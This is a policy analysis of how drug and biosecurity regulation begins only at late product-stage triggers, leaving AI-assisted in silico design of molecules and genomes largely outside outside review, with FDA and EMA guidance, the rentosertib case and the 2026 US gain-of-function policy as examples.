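# AI in early-stage research and the regulation that begins only at the product

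## How regulation attaches to products, and what happens before them

Researchers now use artificial intelligence (AI) to propose medicines, proteins, genomes, chemicals and materials, often long before anyone makes or sells them. Governments regulate most of these things, but the rules tend to take effect at a late and definite event, such as when a company asks to test a drug in people, a manufacturer puts a device on sale, or a laboratory takes possession of a listed pathogen. Such an event is a regulatory trigger. Upstream research is work that comes before any trigger for the eventual product, and downstream oversight is review that begins at the trigger or after it. Researchers can therefore use an AI model to help design a molecule or a genome without anyone outside their organisation looking at it.

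Much of this research is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tool can serve beneficial and harmful ends. During the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), researchers used AI models of proteins to predict which forms of the virus would spread and escape immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Similar predictions could help someone trying to make a pathogen more dangerous. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines biosafety as the practices and containment that prevent unintentional exposure to a pathogen or its unintentional release, and biosecurity as protection against theft, misuse and deliberate release. Its definition of biosecurity covers critical biological information as well as organisms and toxins, so a danger can exist before anyone has made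 a physical product.

### Why rules wait for an event

Regulation needs a defined starting point because officials cannot examine every idea and people need to know when their duties begin. Medicines offer the clearest case. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says its role begins when a drug's sponsor, having screened a molecule in animals, wants to test it in humans. At that point, according to the FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application* page, the molecule "changes in legal status". The sponsor files an application and waits 30 days, during which the agency can check that the trial will not expose its subjects to unreasonable risk. A second review follows all the human testing, when the agency decides whether the sponsor may sell the drug (FDA, *Development Resources*).

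EU product rules start to apply to toys, machinery and many other manufactured goods when a finished item is first supplied on the EU market. The European Commission, in guidance printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022), calls this "the most decisive point in time" for applying the rules. A contract to build something later does not count, nor does handing over a pre-production unit for testing. The rules also do not cover a product that a firm makes for its own use, unless the particular law includes own use.

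American regulation of medicines used to begin even later. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company shipped a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep infections, after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison, and more than 100 people died. Those deaths led to the 1938 law that made firms submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI. The thalidomide disaster then prompted the 1962 amendments, which introduced clinical trials for safety and effectiveness. Congress was responding to harm from finished medicines, and both times it moved review closer to the laboratory without extending it to discovery.

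There were good reasons for regulation to begin at the product. Toxicity is a property of a physical compound at a given dose, so it can be tested. Before human trials, the FDA generally wants, at a minimum, acute toxicity results in at least two animal species and short-term studies lasting from two weeks to three months, according to its *Small Business Assistance* page. A design that exists only on a computer can't be tested this way. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that someone has to synthesise and evaluate an AI-generated sequence before anyone knows whether it has practical value or whether the risks a model predicts are real.

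A regulatory trigger also makes someone accountable. The sponsor of a trial is by definition the person who takes responsibility for it. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024), the sponsor, applicant or manufacturer must also ensure that every algorithm, model and dataset it uses is fit for purpose. Earlier in the research, different groups may have trained the model, gathered the data and produced the design, and none of them has submitted a regulatory application.

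Lawmakers also deliberately protect the freedom of research. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) quotes the Commission's description of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, as "not applicable to any activities related to AI research, testing, and development" before marketing or use. The case for restraint is fairly strong in drug discovery, because a model's error there usually results in a molecule that never reaches the clinic, or in no molecule at all. The trade publication Pink Sheet contrasts this with an error in a late trial, where a model might set a patient's dose. EFPIA, the European drug makers' trade federation, also favors restraint, and its *Position on the use of artificial intelligence in the medicinal product lifecycle* would keep regulators away from uses of AI that affect neither a medicine's balance of benefit and risk nor a regulatory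 decision.

Regulation that begins at the product still affects some earlier work. A sponsor must generate animal data before applying to start human trials, and a manufacturer must finish its design, risk assessment and technical file before it places a product on the market. But this affects only products that get that far, and only the questions the regulator asks. An application for human trials covers three areas: animal studies, manufacturing, and the trial protocols with the people who will run them. It does not cover how the sponsor found the molecule.

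Regulation can also begin before a product is sold. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) identifies several American rules that apply to dangerous products before they reach the market. A laboratory must register with the government before it possesses certain pathogens and toxins, whatever their intended use. A company testing an unregistered pesticide needs an experimental use permit. Lawmakers can also regulate a method. The literature on gene-edited crops, including *Plants Developed by New Genetic Modification Techniques*, distinguishes product-oriented triggers from process-oriented ones. Canada assesses plants with novel traits however the breeder obtained them, while a process-based system typically starts from the use of recombinant DNA technology, as *Rethinking gene-edited crop regulation* explains. A rule that covered molecules because AI designed them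 would be process-based, and it would face the objection critics raise about crops, that identical products would be treated differently because they were developed by different methods.

### Five stages from idea to use

The path from an idea to a product has roughly five stages: design on a computer, laboratory testing, scale-up, approval or registration, and use. Projects may return to earlier stages, and many stop early.

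The design stage is in silico research, which scientists do entirely on a computer rather than in a test tube (in vitro) or in a living cell or organism (in vivo). They use several kinds of AI. Biological AI models learn mainly from biological data such as protein or DNA sequences, and they predict or design molecules and genomes. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* gives the examples of AlphaFold 3, which predicts how biological molecules fit together in complexes, and Evo 2, which models sequences on the scale of whole genomes. Chemists use generators, which propose new structures, and property predictors, which estimate whether a compound is toxic and how the body will absorb, distribute, break down and excrete it. Researchers also use general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to search the literature, analyse data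 and suggest experiments.

The number of AI-enabled biological tools has grown quickly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a count of 1,107 in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. These tools are also being combined with language models. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) is a benchmark of how language models use protein design tools. In such a setup, the user may deal only with a chatbot while a specialised model does the biology, so a rule that covers only one kind of model could easily miss the combination.

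In laboratory testing, researchers synthesise the designed compound or DNA and try it in cells or animals. AI can help interpret the results, and in "self-driving laboratories" it directs the equipment and runs experiments with little or no human participation. The European Medicines Agency also foresees models that replace some animal studies. At scale-up, engineers move from laboratory quantities to steady production, and AI helps them design the process and check quality.

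At approval or registration, an outside authority decides. For medicines, this stage includes the human trials, because the regulator is already involved by then, and the conditions on AI are strict. In Europe, a sponsor that uses a model to analyse a late-stage trial must freeze and document the model before anyone unblinds the data, and may not let it keep learning during the trial. The European regulator considers that AI in drug discovery can have low regulatory impact if poor performance hurts only the developer, but stricter principles apply once the results enter the evidence for review. Once a product is in use, AI sorts reports of side effects and searches them for warning signs. The regulator allows more flexibility here than in late-stage trials, and a model that monitors safety may keep learning from new reports.

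### What counts as a blind spot

A piece of upstream research is a blind spot for a given risk if nobody outside the organisation doing the work both examines that risk and has the power to stop or change the work. The definition is specific to each risk because a regulator may examine one danger closely and another not at all. A blind spot can arise in four ways.

- The law expressly leaves research out. A clause that does this, or that lightens the duties on research, is a research exemption. The AI Act has one for AI made solely for scientific research and development, a phrase that the Act does not define, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out.
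- A regulator looks, but only at product safety. The FDA's review before a first human trial protects the trial's subjects. Whether the software that found the drug could also help someone to find a poison is a question for which that review has no place.
- The rule binds only some actors. The July 2026 US policy on high-risk biology binds researchers and institutions that receive federal money, while it only "strongly encouraged" others to adopt equivalent oversight.
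- The rule waits for a physical object. Registration for dangerous pathogens starts with possession, and a sequence in a file is not a pathogen in a laboratory.

Several of these causes can apply to the same piece of work. A privately funded team that designs a viral genome on a computer and makes nothing is outside the US federal biology policy because of its funding, and outside the pathogen rules because it holds no pathogen. The causes are still worth separating because their remedies differ. A legislature can narrow an exemption by redrafting it. Adding misuse to a product safety review would probably require new expertise, since a toxicologist has no particular training in judging it. Extending the federal biology policy to everyone would take an Act of Congress, as the US government acknowledges in a footnote. Rules that apply only once a physical object exists may be the hardest to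 fix, because someone would have to decide which event on a computer is definite enough to trigger them instead.

Lawmakers who exempt early research have often weighed the matter and concluded that the burden of review would outweigh the harm it prevented, and for many risks they are right. A toxic drug candidate harms no patient until someone takes it, so a regulator loses little by waiting for the first human trial. The case for waiting is weaker when harm can occur without a finished product. If a malicious person would want the design or model itself, it can spread as soon as its makers publish it or lose control of it, and a review at the point of sale comes too late. A gap in oversight that is acceptable for an industrial solvent may therefore not be acceptable for a virus.

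Because some research never leads to a product, the regulatory gap is better defined by what review applies while the work is under way than by counting back from a product. Suppose that a university group trains a model on protein sequences, publishes it along with some designs, and moves on without applying for any approval. This project is a blind spot for any risk that no outsider examines, and a more lasting one than a drug company's project. The FDA will eventually review the company's candidate if it is good enough to pursue, but the university's designs may never trigger a review. The same is true of work by anyone who intends harm, because approval systems depend on people who want permission to sell.

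Research overseen by a funder or an ethics board, but no regulator, is harder to classify. A funder stands outside the organisation and can withhold money, so work that it reviews for misuse is not a blind spot for misuse. Under the US policy, an independent body is to review certain proposals before a federal agency funds them, and an institution that violates the policy can lose its eligibility for federal life-sciences funds for up to five years. The ethics boards that the FDA describes, called institutional review boards, can refuse to approve a study, and the agency monitors them, but their purpose is to protect trial participants. They have nothing to review in a project without human subjects, and their approval of a study does not settle whether the research could be misused. Even a careful in-house committee does not meet the definition if it answers to nobody outside the organisation.

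## Medicines: AI in drug discovery before the regulator is involved

The main American document on AI and medicines is the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for companies that use AI in developing drugs. It applies to AI models that produce information or data to support a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It explicitly and without conditions excludes drug discovery, the search for a molecule worth developing. It also excludes "operational efficiencies", such as allocating resources or drafting a submission, but only where these do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study.

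In footnote 10 of its guidance, the FDA acknowledges that the life cycle of a drug "generally also includes drug discovery", but it excludes discovery from its own use of the term. The guidance covers the life cycle from nonclinical work, meaning laboratory and animal studies, through human trials and manufacturing to the monitoring of drugs on sale. Henderson (2026) notes in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* that an earlier FDA discussion paper, from May 2023, covered discovery as well as the later phases. The agency does not explain the narrower scope in either the scope clause or the footnote.

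### What a model inside the scope must undergo

When a use of AI is in scope, the FDA wants to know whether the model is credible for its context of use, meaning its specific role and scope in answering a defined question. One of the agency's hypothetical examples involves a drug with a life-threatening side effect. In earlier trials, every participant was observed for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants who could go home. The question is which participants don't need inpatient monitoring. The context of use is a model that sorts participants by their baseline characteristics and laboratory values, with its output as the only evidence used to decide who stays.

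Defining the question and the context of use are the first two of seven steps. Next the sponsor assesses model risk, which depends on how much the model's output counts relative to other evidence and how serious a wrong decision would be. The monitoring model rates high on both. The FDA rates the risk of an AI system that checks the fill level of vials as medium, because an error would be serious but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch. The sponsor then plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and any departures from it, and decides whether the model is adequate for the intended use. For a high-risk model, the FDA may ask about its architecture, its training data, its performance with confidence intervals, and how the developers kept the test data separate. If the model is inadequate, the sponsor can add other evidence,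 test the model more rigorously, add controls, change the modelling approach or give up that use.

All of this is recommended rather than required, because FDA guidance does not bind companies. The guidance also defines model risk narrowly, as the possibility that an output leads to a wrong decision and so to harm, "and not risk intrinsic to the model". A model that predicted toxicity accurately would do well in such an assessment, even if someone could misuse its predictions. Extending the same guidance back to discovery would therefore not create a review for misuse.

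Whether the FDA's guidance covers a piece of software depends on how it is used. A toxicity predictor that helps chemists choose among designs is part of discovery, which the guidance doesn't cover. If the company later submits the predictor's output to justify doing fewer animal studies, the guidance does cover that use, and the FDA gives reducing animal studies as an example. The agency encourages sponsors who are unsure about a use to ask early.

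### The state of the guidance and the European position

The guidance was still a draft in the autumn of 2026. The FDA's list of drug guidances, *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, has no final version up to 20 October, and Dunn and Beltran (2026) still cited the draft in *Beyond survivorship bias* in November. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the departures of the commissioner, Marty Makary, and the chief AI officer had left the pace of the agency's plans uncertain, although the acting commissioner called AI a top priority. A final text might appear under another name, since the FDA (2026) now writes "Super Intelligence" for AI under a September executive order. If the FDA finalised the draft as it stands, the guidance would not cover discovery. According to Dunn and Beltran, the FDA also excluded discovery from a March 2026 draft on new approach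 methodologies, which are human-relevant laboratory and computer methods that can reduce animal testing.

The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) have agreed on ten broad principles, set out in EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). Under these principles, developers should clearly define a model's context of use, match validation and oversight to its risk, document where its data came from and keep checking its performance. The principles cover AI that generates or analyses evidence in phases "including" the nonclinical, clinical, post-marketing and manufacturing ones. That list omits discovery, but EMA's announcement (2026) described the principles as running "from early research". The difference has little practical effect because the principles are not formal guidance and do not require developers to tell a regulator anything.

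The European Medicines Agency does cover discovery in its 2024 reflection paper, and Henderson advises companies not to assume that discovery tools will always be out of scope. For now the two regulators are closer than their wording suggests, because the European agency's stricter principles, those for nonclinical work, apply only once discovery results enter the evidence for review. For uses that affect patient safety, such as modelling that informs the first human trial, the sponsor may then have to test the model on new data and fix the analysis in advance. The sponsor should also review its models and datasets for ethical problems and for bias against people with less common genotypes, but this internal review does not amount to outside oversight.

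The European paper sorts AI uses by "high patient risk" and "high regulatory impact". According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the agency chose these terms because the EU AI Act already defines "high-risk". A discovery model that could help someone design a poison fits neither category unless it also affects a patient or a regulatory decision.

### Why later testing might make early review unnecessary

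The argument for not regulating discovery is that a drug candidate must pass animal or equivalent tests, and then human trials, before a company can sell it. Those tests examine the molecule itself, so they apply equally whether a chemist or an AI model proposed it. A flawed discovery tool will mostly produce candidates that fail the tests at the developer's expense. A regulator who inspected the tool would learn little about the drug beyond what the tests show more reliably, and would spend most of the effort on molecules that nobody will ever take.

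This is a good argument about patient safety, but it depends on the later tests being independent of the discovery tools, and that may be changing. The FDA is encouraging companies to replace animal studies with other methods, including AI models. A company could then use one model to design a molecule and a closely related one to judge its safety. If both models learned from the same data, they might make the same mistakes. Dunn and Beltran point out that a generator can improve a molecule's predicted safety without making the molecule any safer. Human trials would still follow, but the first volunteers would have less independent protection. The FDA's draft covers a safety model whose output supports a regulatory decision, so the credibility framework may matter more to these volunteers than the exclusion of discovery.

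All molecules go through the same tests, but how well the tests protect people depends partly on which molecules are tested. Suppose the tests miss one dangerous compound in ten. If 10 of every 100 candidates are dangerous, one gets through. If a new design method raises that to 30, three get through with the same tests. Chemists have long rejected suspicious structures before testing, so the past success of animal studies and trials is partly due to that caution.

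Animal tests do miss some dangers. TAK-994, an experimental drug that activated the orexin 2 receptor, gave no early sign of liver damage in repeat-dose studies in rats and monkeys, but its developers withdrew it from a Phase 2 trial after severe liver injury appeared. Mouse studies during clinical development later found dying liver cells at high doses. The case is evidence about the limits of animal testing rather than about AI. The trial did expose the danger before the drug reached the market, but participants were harmed, and a better choice of drug candidate would have spared them.

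Many candidates never reach a regulator. A company that drops a compound before human trials has nothing to file, so the FDA doesn't learn what the compound was or why the company abandoned it. Patients aren't directly harmed, since nobody takes a discarded drug, but knowledge of the failure stays inside the company, where other developers can't learn from it.

Later testing, however good, does not reduce the risk of misuse, because a person who uses a discovery tool to look for something harmful never applies for approval. Researchers showed in 2022 that such misuse is possible when they directed a drug-discovery model towards toxic molecules. It is also not obvious that a drug regulator should handle this risk, since the FDA usually deals with companies that have a product to develop.

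### Safety models and the compounds nobody tested

Dunn and Beltran examine how the old habit of rejecting compounds before testing affects AI. Safety models learn from compounds that organisations chose to make and test. Compounds that chemists rejected early for safety reasons left little or no data, which creates a form of survivorship bias. A generative model may now propose molecules that resemble the rejected ones. The safety model must then assess chemistry for which its training data contain few failures, and the lack of recorded failures can easily be mistaken for safety.

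Their framework is called REGARD, for Reassessing Evidence, Guardrails, and Authority for Responsible Discovery. It treats a safety model's risk as its expected error over a given population of candidates, and it distinguishes three populations. Developers normally measure the error on compounds with recorded results. They would get a different figure for everything that chemists proposed in the past, tested or not, and another for what a new generator proposes in its intended use. The difference between the error that matters and the error that developers measure breaks down as follows:

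*error in the intended use − measured error = effect of a changed biological context + effect of the generator's different proposals + effect of past selection*

This is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever the numbers are. Its terms are hard to estimate, and REGARD concentrates on past selection. Statisticians can often correct for uneven selection by giving more weight to results from the kinds of compound that were rarely tested. But if a rule kept every compound of some kind out of testing, there are no results to weight, and only new experiments or outside evidence can fill the gap.

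A hypothetical example shows why companies would need records of what they rejected. Suppose that chemists avoided a group of compounds because they might break down into reactive products in the body, and that this group made up 8% of past proposals but only 1% of fully tested compounds. A new generator places 15% of its proposals in that group. Measured against the tested compounds, the generator looks 15 times as likely as chemists to propose such a molecule. Measured against the chemists' past proposals, it is 1.875 times as likely. A company that kept only its test results could calculate only the first figure, which is misleading.

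REGARD sets out two questions for a company that relies on a safety model. They apply only when the generator makes significant use of previously avoided chemistry and the safety model has real influence over which candidates advance. The first is whether past selection has left too few results to support the model's predictions. If it has, the company should run targeted experiments, seek independent confirmation or limit what the model may decide. The second is whether the old rule gave credible protection that nothing now replaces. The company needs to answer the questions separately because a new laboratory test might restore the protection without supplying the missing results, while further results would not by themselves show that anything still guards against the danger.

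The best data Dunn and Beltran cite come from a 2025 study by Shinozawa and colleagues of 51 compounds that a pharmaceutical developer had abandoned because of liver toxicity. The researchers tested the compounds on a liver cell line and on small pieces of engineered human liver tissue. At least one test flagged 38 of the compounds, and both missed the other 13, about a quarter of the total. Both tests flagged only 18, while the cell-line test alone flagged 5 and the tissue test alone flagged 15. Records of failed drugs are clearly useful for finding the weak points of safety tests, but the study did not establish whether every compound would have injured people, and it does not show that AI has brought back a danger that chemists used to exclude.

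Old exclusions were sometimes wrong too. Drug developers have treated blockage of a heart channel called hERG as a warning of a dangerous heart rhythm. Verapamil blocks hERG but carries a low risk of that rhythm because it also blocks another channel. REGARD therefore allows a company to retire an old rule if the rule lacks support or a better test covers the same danger.

The framework itself has not been tested yet. Dunn and Beltran propose to compare two ways of making decisions, using the same candidates, safety model and budget but giving only one the history of exclusions. They would start with liver injury and then repeat the comparison for heart risks. If the history brought no meaningful benefit, they would narrow or drop the extra requirements. For now they have a plausible mechanism for harm but no demonstrated case of it, which is a reason to examine safety models closely rather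 than to license every discovery tool. They would also let an authorised party inspect a company's records in confidence, so companies would not have to publish their failed designs.

### Rentosertib, from target to Phase 3

Rentosertib is a candidate drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used a predictive AI model to identify the protein TNIK as a target, then generative AI to design a molecule that blocks it. The company's scientists tested the molecule in live animals. It took roughly 18 months to go from discovering the target to nominating a preclinical candidate, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. The review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts the industry norm at three to five years. In the United States, companies do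 not have to file an application during this period.

Insilico first needed outside permission when it wanted to give the drug to people. By then AI had found the target and designed the molecule. One early trial involved 78 healthy volunteers, and the company ran another in China. Insilico was launching the American part of Phase 2 a month after the FDA cleared it, according to GEN's *Insilico's AI Candidate for IPF Doses First Patient in Phase II*. The Chinese part had already begun.

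Insilico had to explain in its FDA application what the molecule did in animals and how it would make the drug, but not how its models had found the target or designed the molecule. Such applications are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company described its AI there, though it chose to do so in a scientific journal. The FDA's later draft guidance would not have required more, since it excludes discovery, which includes both finding a target and designing a molecule. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* counts "over 500 submissions with AI components" from 2016 to 2023, but because submissions need not describe AI used in discovery, that count does not measure how many drugs AI helped to discover.

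The drug then went through ordinary clinical testing. In the Chinese Phase 2a trial, investigators randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients who took 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98.4 mL in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can forcibly breathe out after a full breath, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). The estimate is imprecise because each group had only about 18 patients. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the drug as safe and tolerable but reports rare adverse events, including liver toxicity.

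Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico decided to skip Phase 2b and go straight to Phase 3 in China. It announced the trial in July 2026 and aimed to enrol the first patient by September. The plan is to follow 320 patients over the age of 40 for 52 weeks, with neither patients nor doctors knowing who receives the placebo. Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) calls the design "surprisingly traditional". Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that the company can reach a candidate in 9 to 18 months, "but after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic."

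The trial can show whether rentosertib helps patients without anyone examining the software used to design it. It will not provide information about the other molecules that the software generated and Insilico set aside, and the FDA has no reason to ask about them when it reviews an application to test one drug in people.

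## Biology: rules for experiments that leave computer-only research out

Drug regulators can wait for a finished candidate, but a laboratory that works with a dangerous pathogen could start an outbreak years before it had anything to sell. The US government therefore oversees some biological research while scientists are still doing it, earlier than official review begins in medicine. But this oversight applies to work with physical organisms and mostly doesn't cover research done only on a computer.

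### Law for listed agents, funding conditions for the rest

The Federal Select Agent Program covers pathogens and toxins that the government has listed as severe threats to people, animals or crops. A laboratory must register before it possesses, uses or transfers one of them, and the FBI checks the people who will have access. Possession without registration can be a crime, whoever funds the work. The Congressional Research Service finds no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties beyond this programme. Everything else falls under a mixture of narrower laws, guidance and self-governance.

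A list lets a laboratory tell whether it holds a listed agent, but nobody can list an organism that does not yet exist. The programme's regulations also cover some genetic material from listed agents, including synthetic material, but only in physical form, not as a computer file.

Most other oversight is a condition of federal funding. Institutions that take grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, must follow its guidelines on recombinant and synthetic DNA and keep a biosafety committee. In August 2026, NIH (2026) proposed to replace those guidelines with a broader policy that would also cover unmodified pathogens, toxins and prions. The new policy would still be a condition of funding and would apply to research "in laboratory settings". The comment period closed on 19 October, and Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list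 of rule changes for researchers, still listed the draft as under consideration in late November.

### Computation before the 2026 policy

Well before the current rules, Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in The New York Times that a federal advisory board revising the rules on risky pathogen research had also considered software that might work out how to make a pathogen spread faster.

The government's next policy, released in May 2024, set up two categories of oversight, as NIH explained to its grantees. One covered dual-use research of concern on listed agents, which included all select agents and most of the other pathogens that NIH ranks as dangerous. The other covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. In silico research was in neither category. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* dealt with computational models in a section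 headed "Voluntary Guidance", alongside research on lower-risk agents.

According to a summary by the Center for Health Security (2024) at Johns Hopkins University, a national security memorandum later in 2024 gave White House offices 540 days to develop guidance on the benefits and risks of in silico biological research. It also called for the National Science Foundation to bring universities and publishers together on voluntary standards for publishing computational models and data. The foundation sponsored a workshop on the subject at the National Academies in April 2025. The National Academies noted in its announcement that existing policies focus on physical laboratory work and give little help in judging what computational studies produce.

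Institutions were to start applying the 2024 policy on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order paused federally funded research that could make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)* page. On 7 May, NIH withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy in its *Implementation Update*. In June, it began to end support for research covered by the order in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and to suspend the rest, according to the University of Maine. The replacement policy was released on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

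### What the July 2026 policy covers

The new policy drops the list of agents and looks at what an experiment might lead to. Its central category is dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work on a biological agent that aims at one of seven outcomes, produces one or runs a substantial risk of doing so, and that could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Both parts of the test must be met. The seven outcomes are:

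1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from molecules of the opposite handedness to those in nature;
2. weakening useful immunity or a vaccine;
3. making the agent resist treatment or evade detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
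7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The U.S. Government sorts research into four groups for funding.

| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research, which could lead to a listed outcome and to serious harm | Allowed only after an independent body has reviewed it to ensure that it does not fall in the prohibited group |
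| Research in a country of concern, or abroad by an institution or individual of concern | Prohibited |
| Other risky research in countries with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after an assessment of the threat and of the institution's ability to manage it |

The definition of "potential" requires experts to expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", so the rules don't cover an experiment that could technically produce it but very probably won't.

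The rules apply to lead scientists who receive or apply for federal life-sciences money, the institutions that receive it, and the agencies that award it. Before applying, the lead scientist must decide whether the project is dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and attest to the answer in writing. The institution certifies the application. If the project may qualify, the scientist must also prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits with an institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest.

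An interested funder then asks for a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. These go to a single government-wide review body, which includes specialists in fields from microbiology to law enforcement and should give its recommendation within 90 days. The funder makes the final decision. A risk plan can't get a prohibited experiment approved, because the plan is meant to change the work so that it is no longer prohibited. The committee checks a funded project at least once a year. A scientist whose work unexpectedly seems to meet the definition must stop and notify the funder within 24 hours.

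Penalties include the loss of current grants and up to five years' exclusion from federal life-sciences funding. Grant terms will also make compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay, a phrase that points to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages from those who obtain its money with false statements. A careless attestation could cost a university far more than the grant. Institutions may also be punished for failing to recognise and report unplanned prohibited research.

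The policy's deadlines run from 20 July. Agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, although an earlier passage gives them 180 days for the guidance rather than 120. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to create their committees. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, points out another inconsistency. One section requires a committee only where federally funded research has the potential for dangerous gain of function, while another requires one at any institution that receives federal life-sciences funding. Research that NIH flagged in 2025 stays paused until the new system is working, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). In late November, Harvard Medical School was still telling its researchers to watch for the agency's guidance.

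### "Not prohibited" and "not reviewed"

The policy deals with computation in one short paragraph. Under its first sentence, the policy applies to proposals that include "plans to create or modify a biological agent" if the agent would meet the definition of dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and "is the result of in silico research", so designing an agent on a computer first does not exempt the work of making it.

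The policy does not prohibit "purely computational" research "unless it involves an entity of concern". Such research may include building models and software or using them to design novel forms of biological agents. The exception more likely follows from the general ban on funding life-sciences research with those entities than from a judgement that some designs are too sensitive to share. That ban covers both computational and laboratory work.

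Finally, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy is to convene a group of agencies to monitor advances where biology and AI meet. The policy's text gives the group no deadline and no power to examine or stop a project, although Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes it as an oversight body that will review how scientists use the technology.

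Computational research is still not exempt from the policy as a whole. The government defines life-sciences research to include bioinformatics, and it requires institutions with federal life-sciences funding to evaluate all their proposed and ongoing life-sciences research against the four groups. The law firm Butler Snow's *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research* gives clients the same interpretation. A scientist who applies for federal money to design proteins on a computer must therefore decide whether the project meets the definitions, considering "informational" as well as biological risks, and attest to the answer. The policy's definition of serious harm to society can include an information hazard, such as the harm a published design might do.

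The text seems to require evaluation and attestation for federally funded computational work, but probably not independent review. The definitions cover research "with a biological agent", which means an organism, infectious material or a component of one, capable of causing harm. A sequence in a file doesn't easily fit that description. Under the first sentence of the paragraph, the policy also applies where someone plans to make or modify the agent, which would be odd to specify if it covered design anyway. One could still argue that a computational project might need independent review, since potential gain-of-function research is subject to review rather than prohibited, and lifting a prohibition does not lift a review requirement. The agencies' guidance could settle the matter either way.

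Funders must check the attestations of every proposal they consider for funding and identify prohibited or potentially prohibited research that the applicant missed. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of the negative attestations each year. A funder can also decline to fund a proposal for its own reasons, but it has no standard for judging a dangerous design that nobody intends to make. Applicants must state whether their research is dangerous gain-of-function research, and an applicant whose work is purely computational can truthfully answer no.

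### Two proposals that differ only in where they stop

Suppose two university teams apply to the same federal agency. Both want to use the same AI model to design a modified version of the same pathogen, and experts would expect the modified version to have one of the seven properties and to threaten public health. The first team will make and test the modified pathogen, while the second will publish its design without making the pathogen.

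If the first team aims to achieve the listed property, its project is prohibited and the agency can't fund it. If the property is only a possible result, the team needs its committee's analysis, a full assessment, a plan to keep the property from appearing, and a recommendation from the independent body. The recommendation alone could take 90 days.

The second team evaluates its project, attests that it is not dangerous gain-of-function research, and submits an application, which its institution certifies. The agency may then fund the project as usual. On the more likely reading of the policy, no independent reviewer has to consider whether the design should exist or who should see it. The policy suggests that journals consider stricter review of manuscripts describing potential gain-of-function research, but journals can ignore this, and a team can post a design online without a journal.

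The difference in treatment makes sense for biosafety, because the first team could infect a technician or let the pathogen escape, and the second team could do neither. It makes less sense for biosecurity, which covers information as well as organisms, because both teams would produce the same design. Anyone who wanted to misuse the second team's design would still have to make it, and any DNA they ordered might be screened. But that screening happens after publication, and neither the university nor the funder is responsible for it.

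The policy would require nothing of a company that carried out either project without any federal funding. The select agent rules would still apply to the company's laboratory if the pathogen or the new version of it was on the list.

### How far a funding condition reaches

A university that receives federal life-sciences funds must also look for potential gain-of-function research paid for by other sponsors, and report it to its main federal funder every year. This requirement closes part of a gap exposed in 2022, when Boston University was criticized for a coronavirus experiment. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research* reports the university's position that the rules did not cover its study because it was not federally funded. Under the 2026 policy, the university would have to evaluate and report a study of that kind if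 it qualified. The ban would still not apply, because it covers only federal support.

For companies and institutes that take no federal money, the government relies on encouraging them to adopt equivalent oversight and warning that failure to do so may affect their eligibility for funds later. The warning gives little incentive to a firm that never expects to apply. An interagency group is to explore regulation or legislation for privately funded research. This gap in oversight matters more for computation than for experiments, because work with dangerous pathogens needs expensive laboratories, many of them in institutions with federal grants, whereas private companies can train and run biological AI models without federal money.

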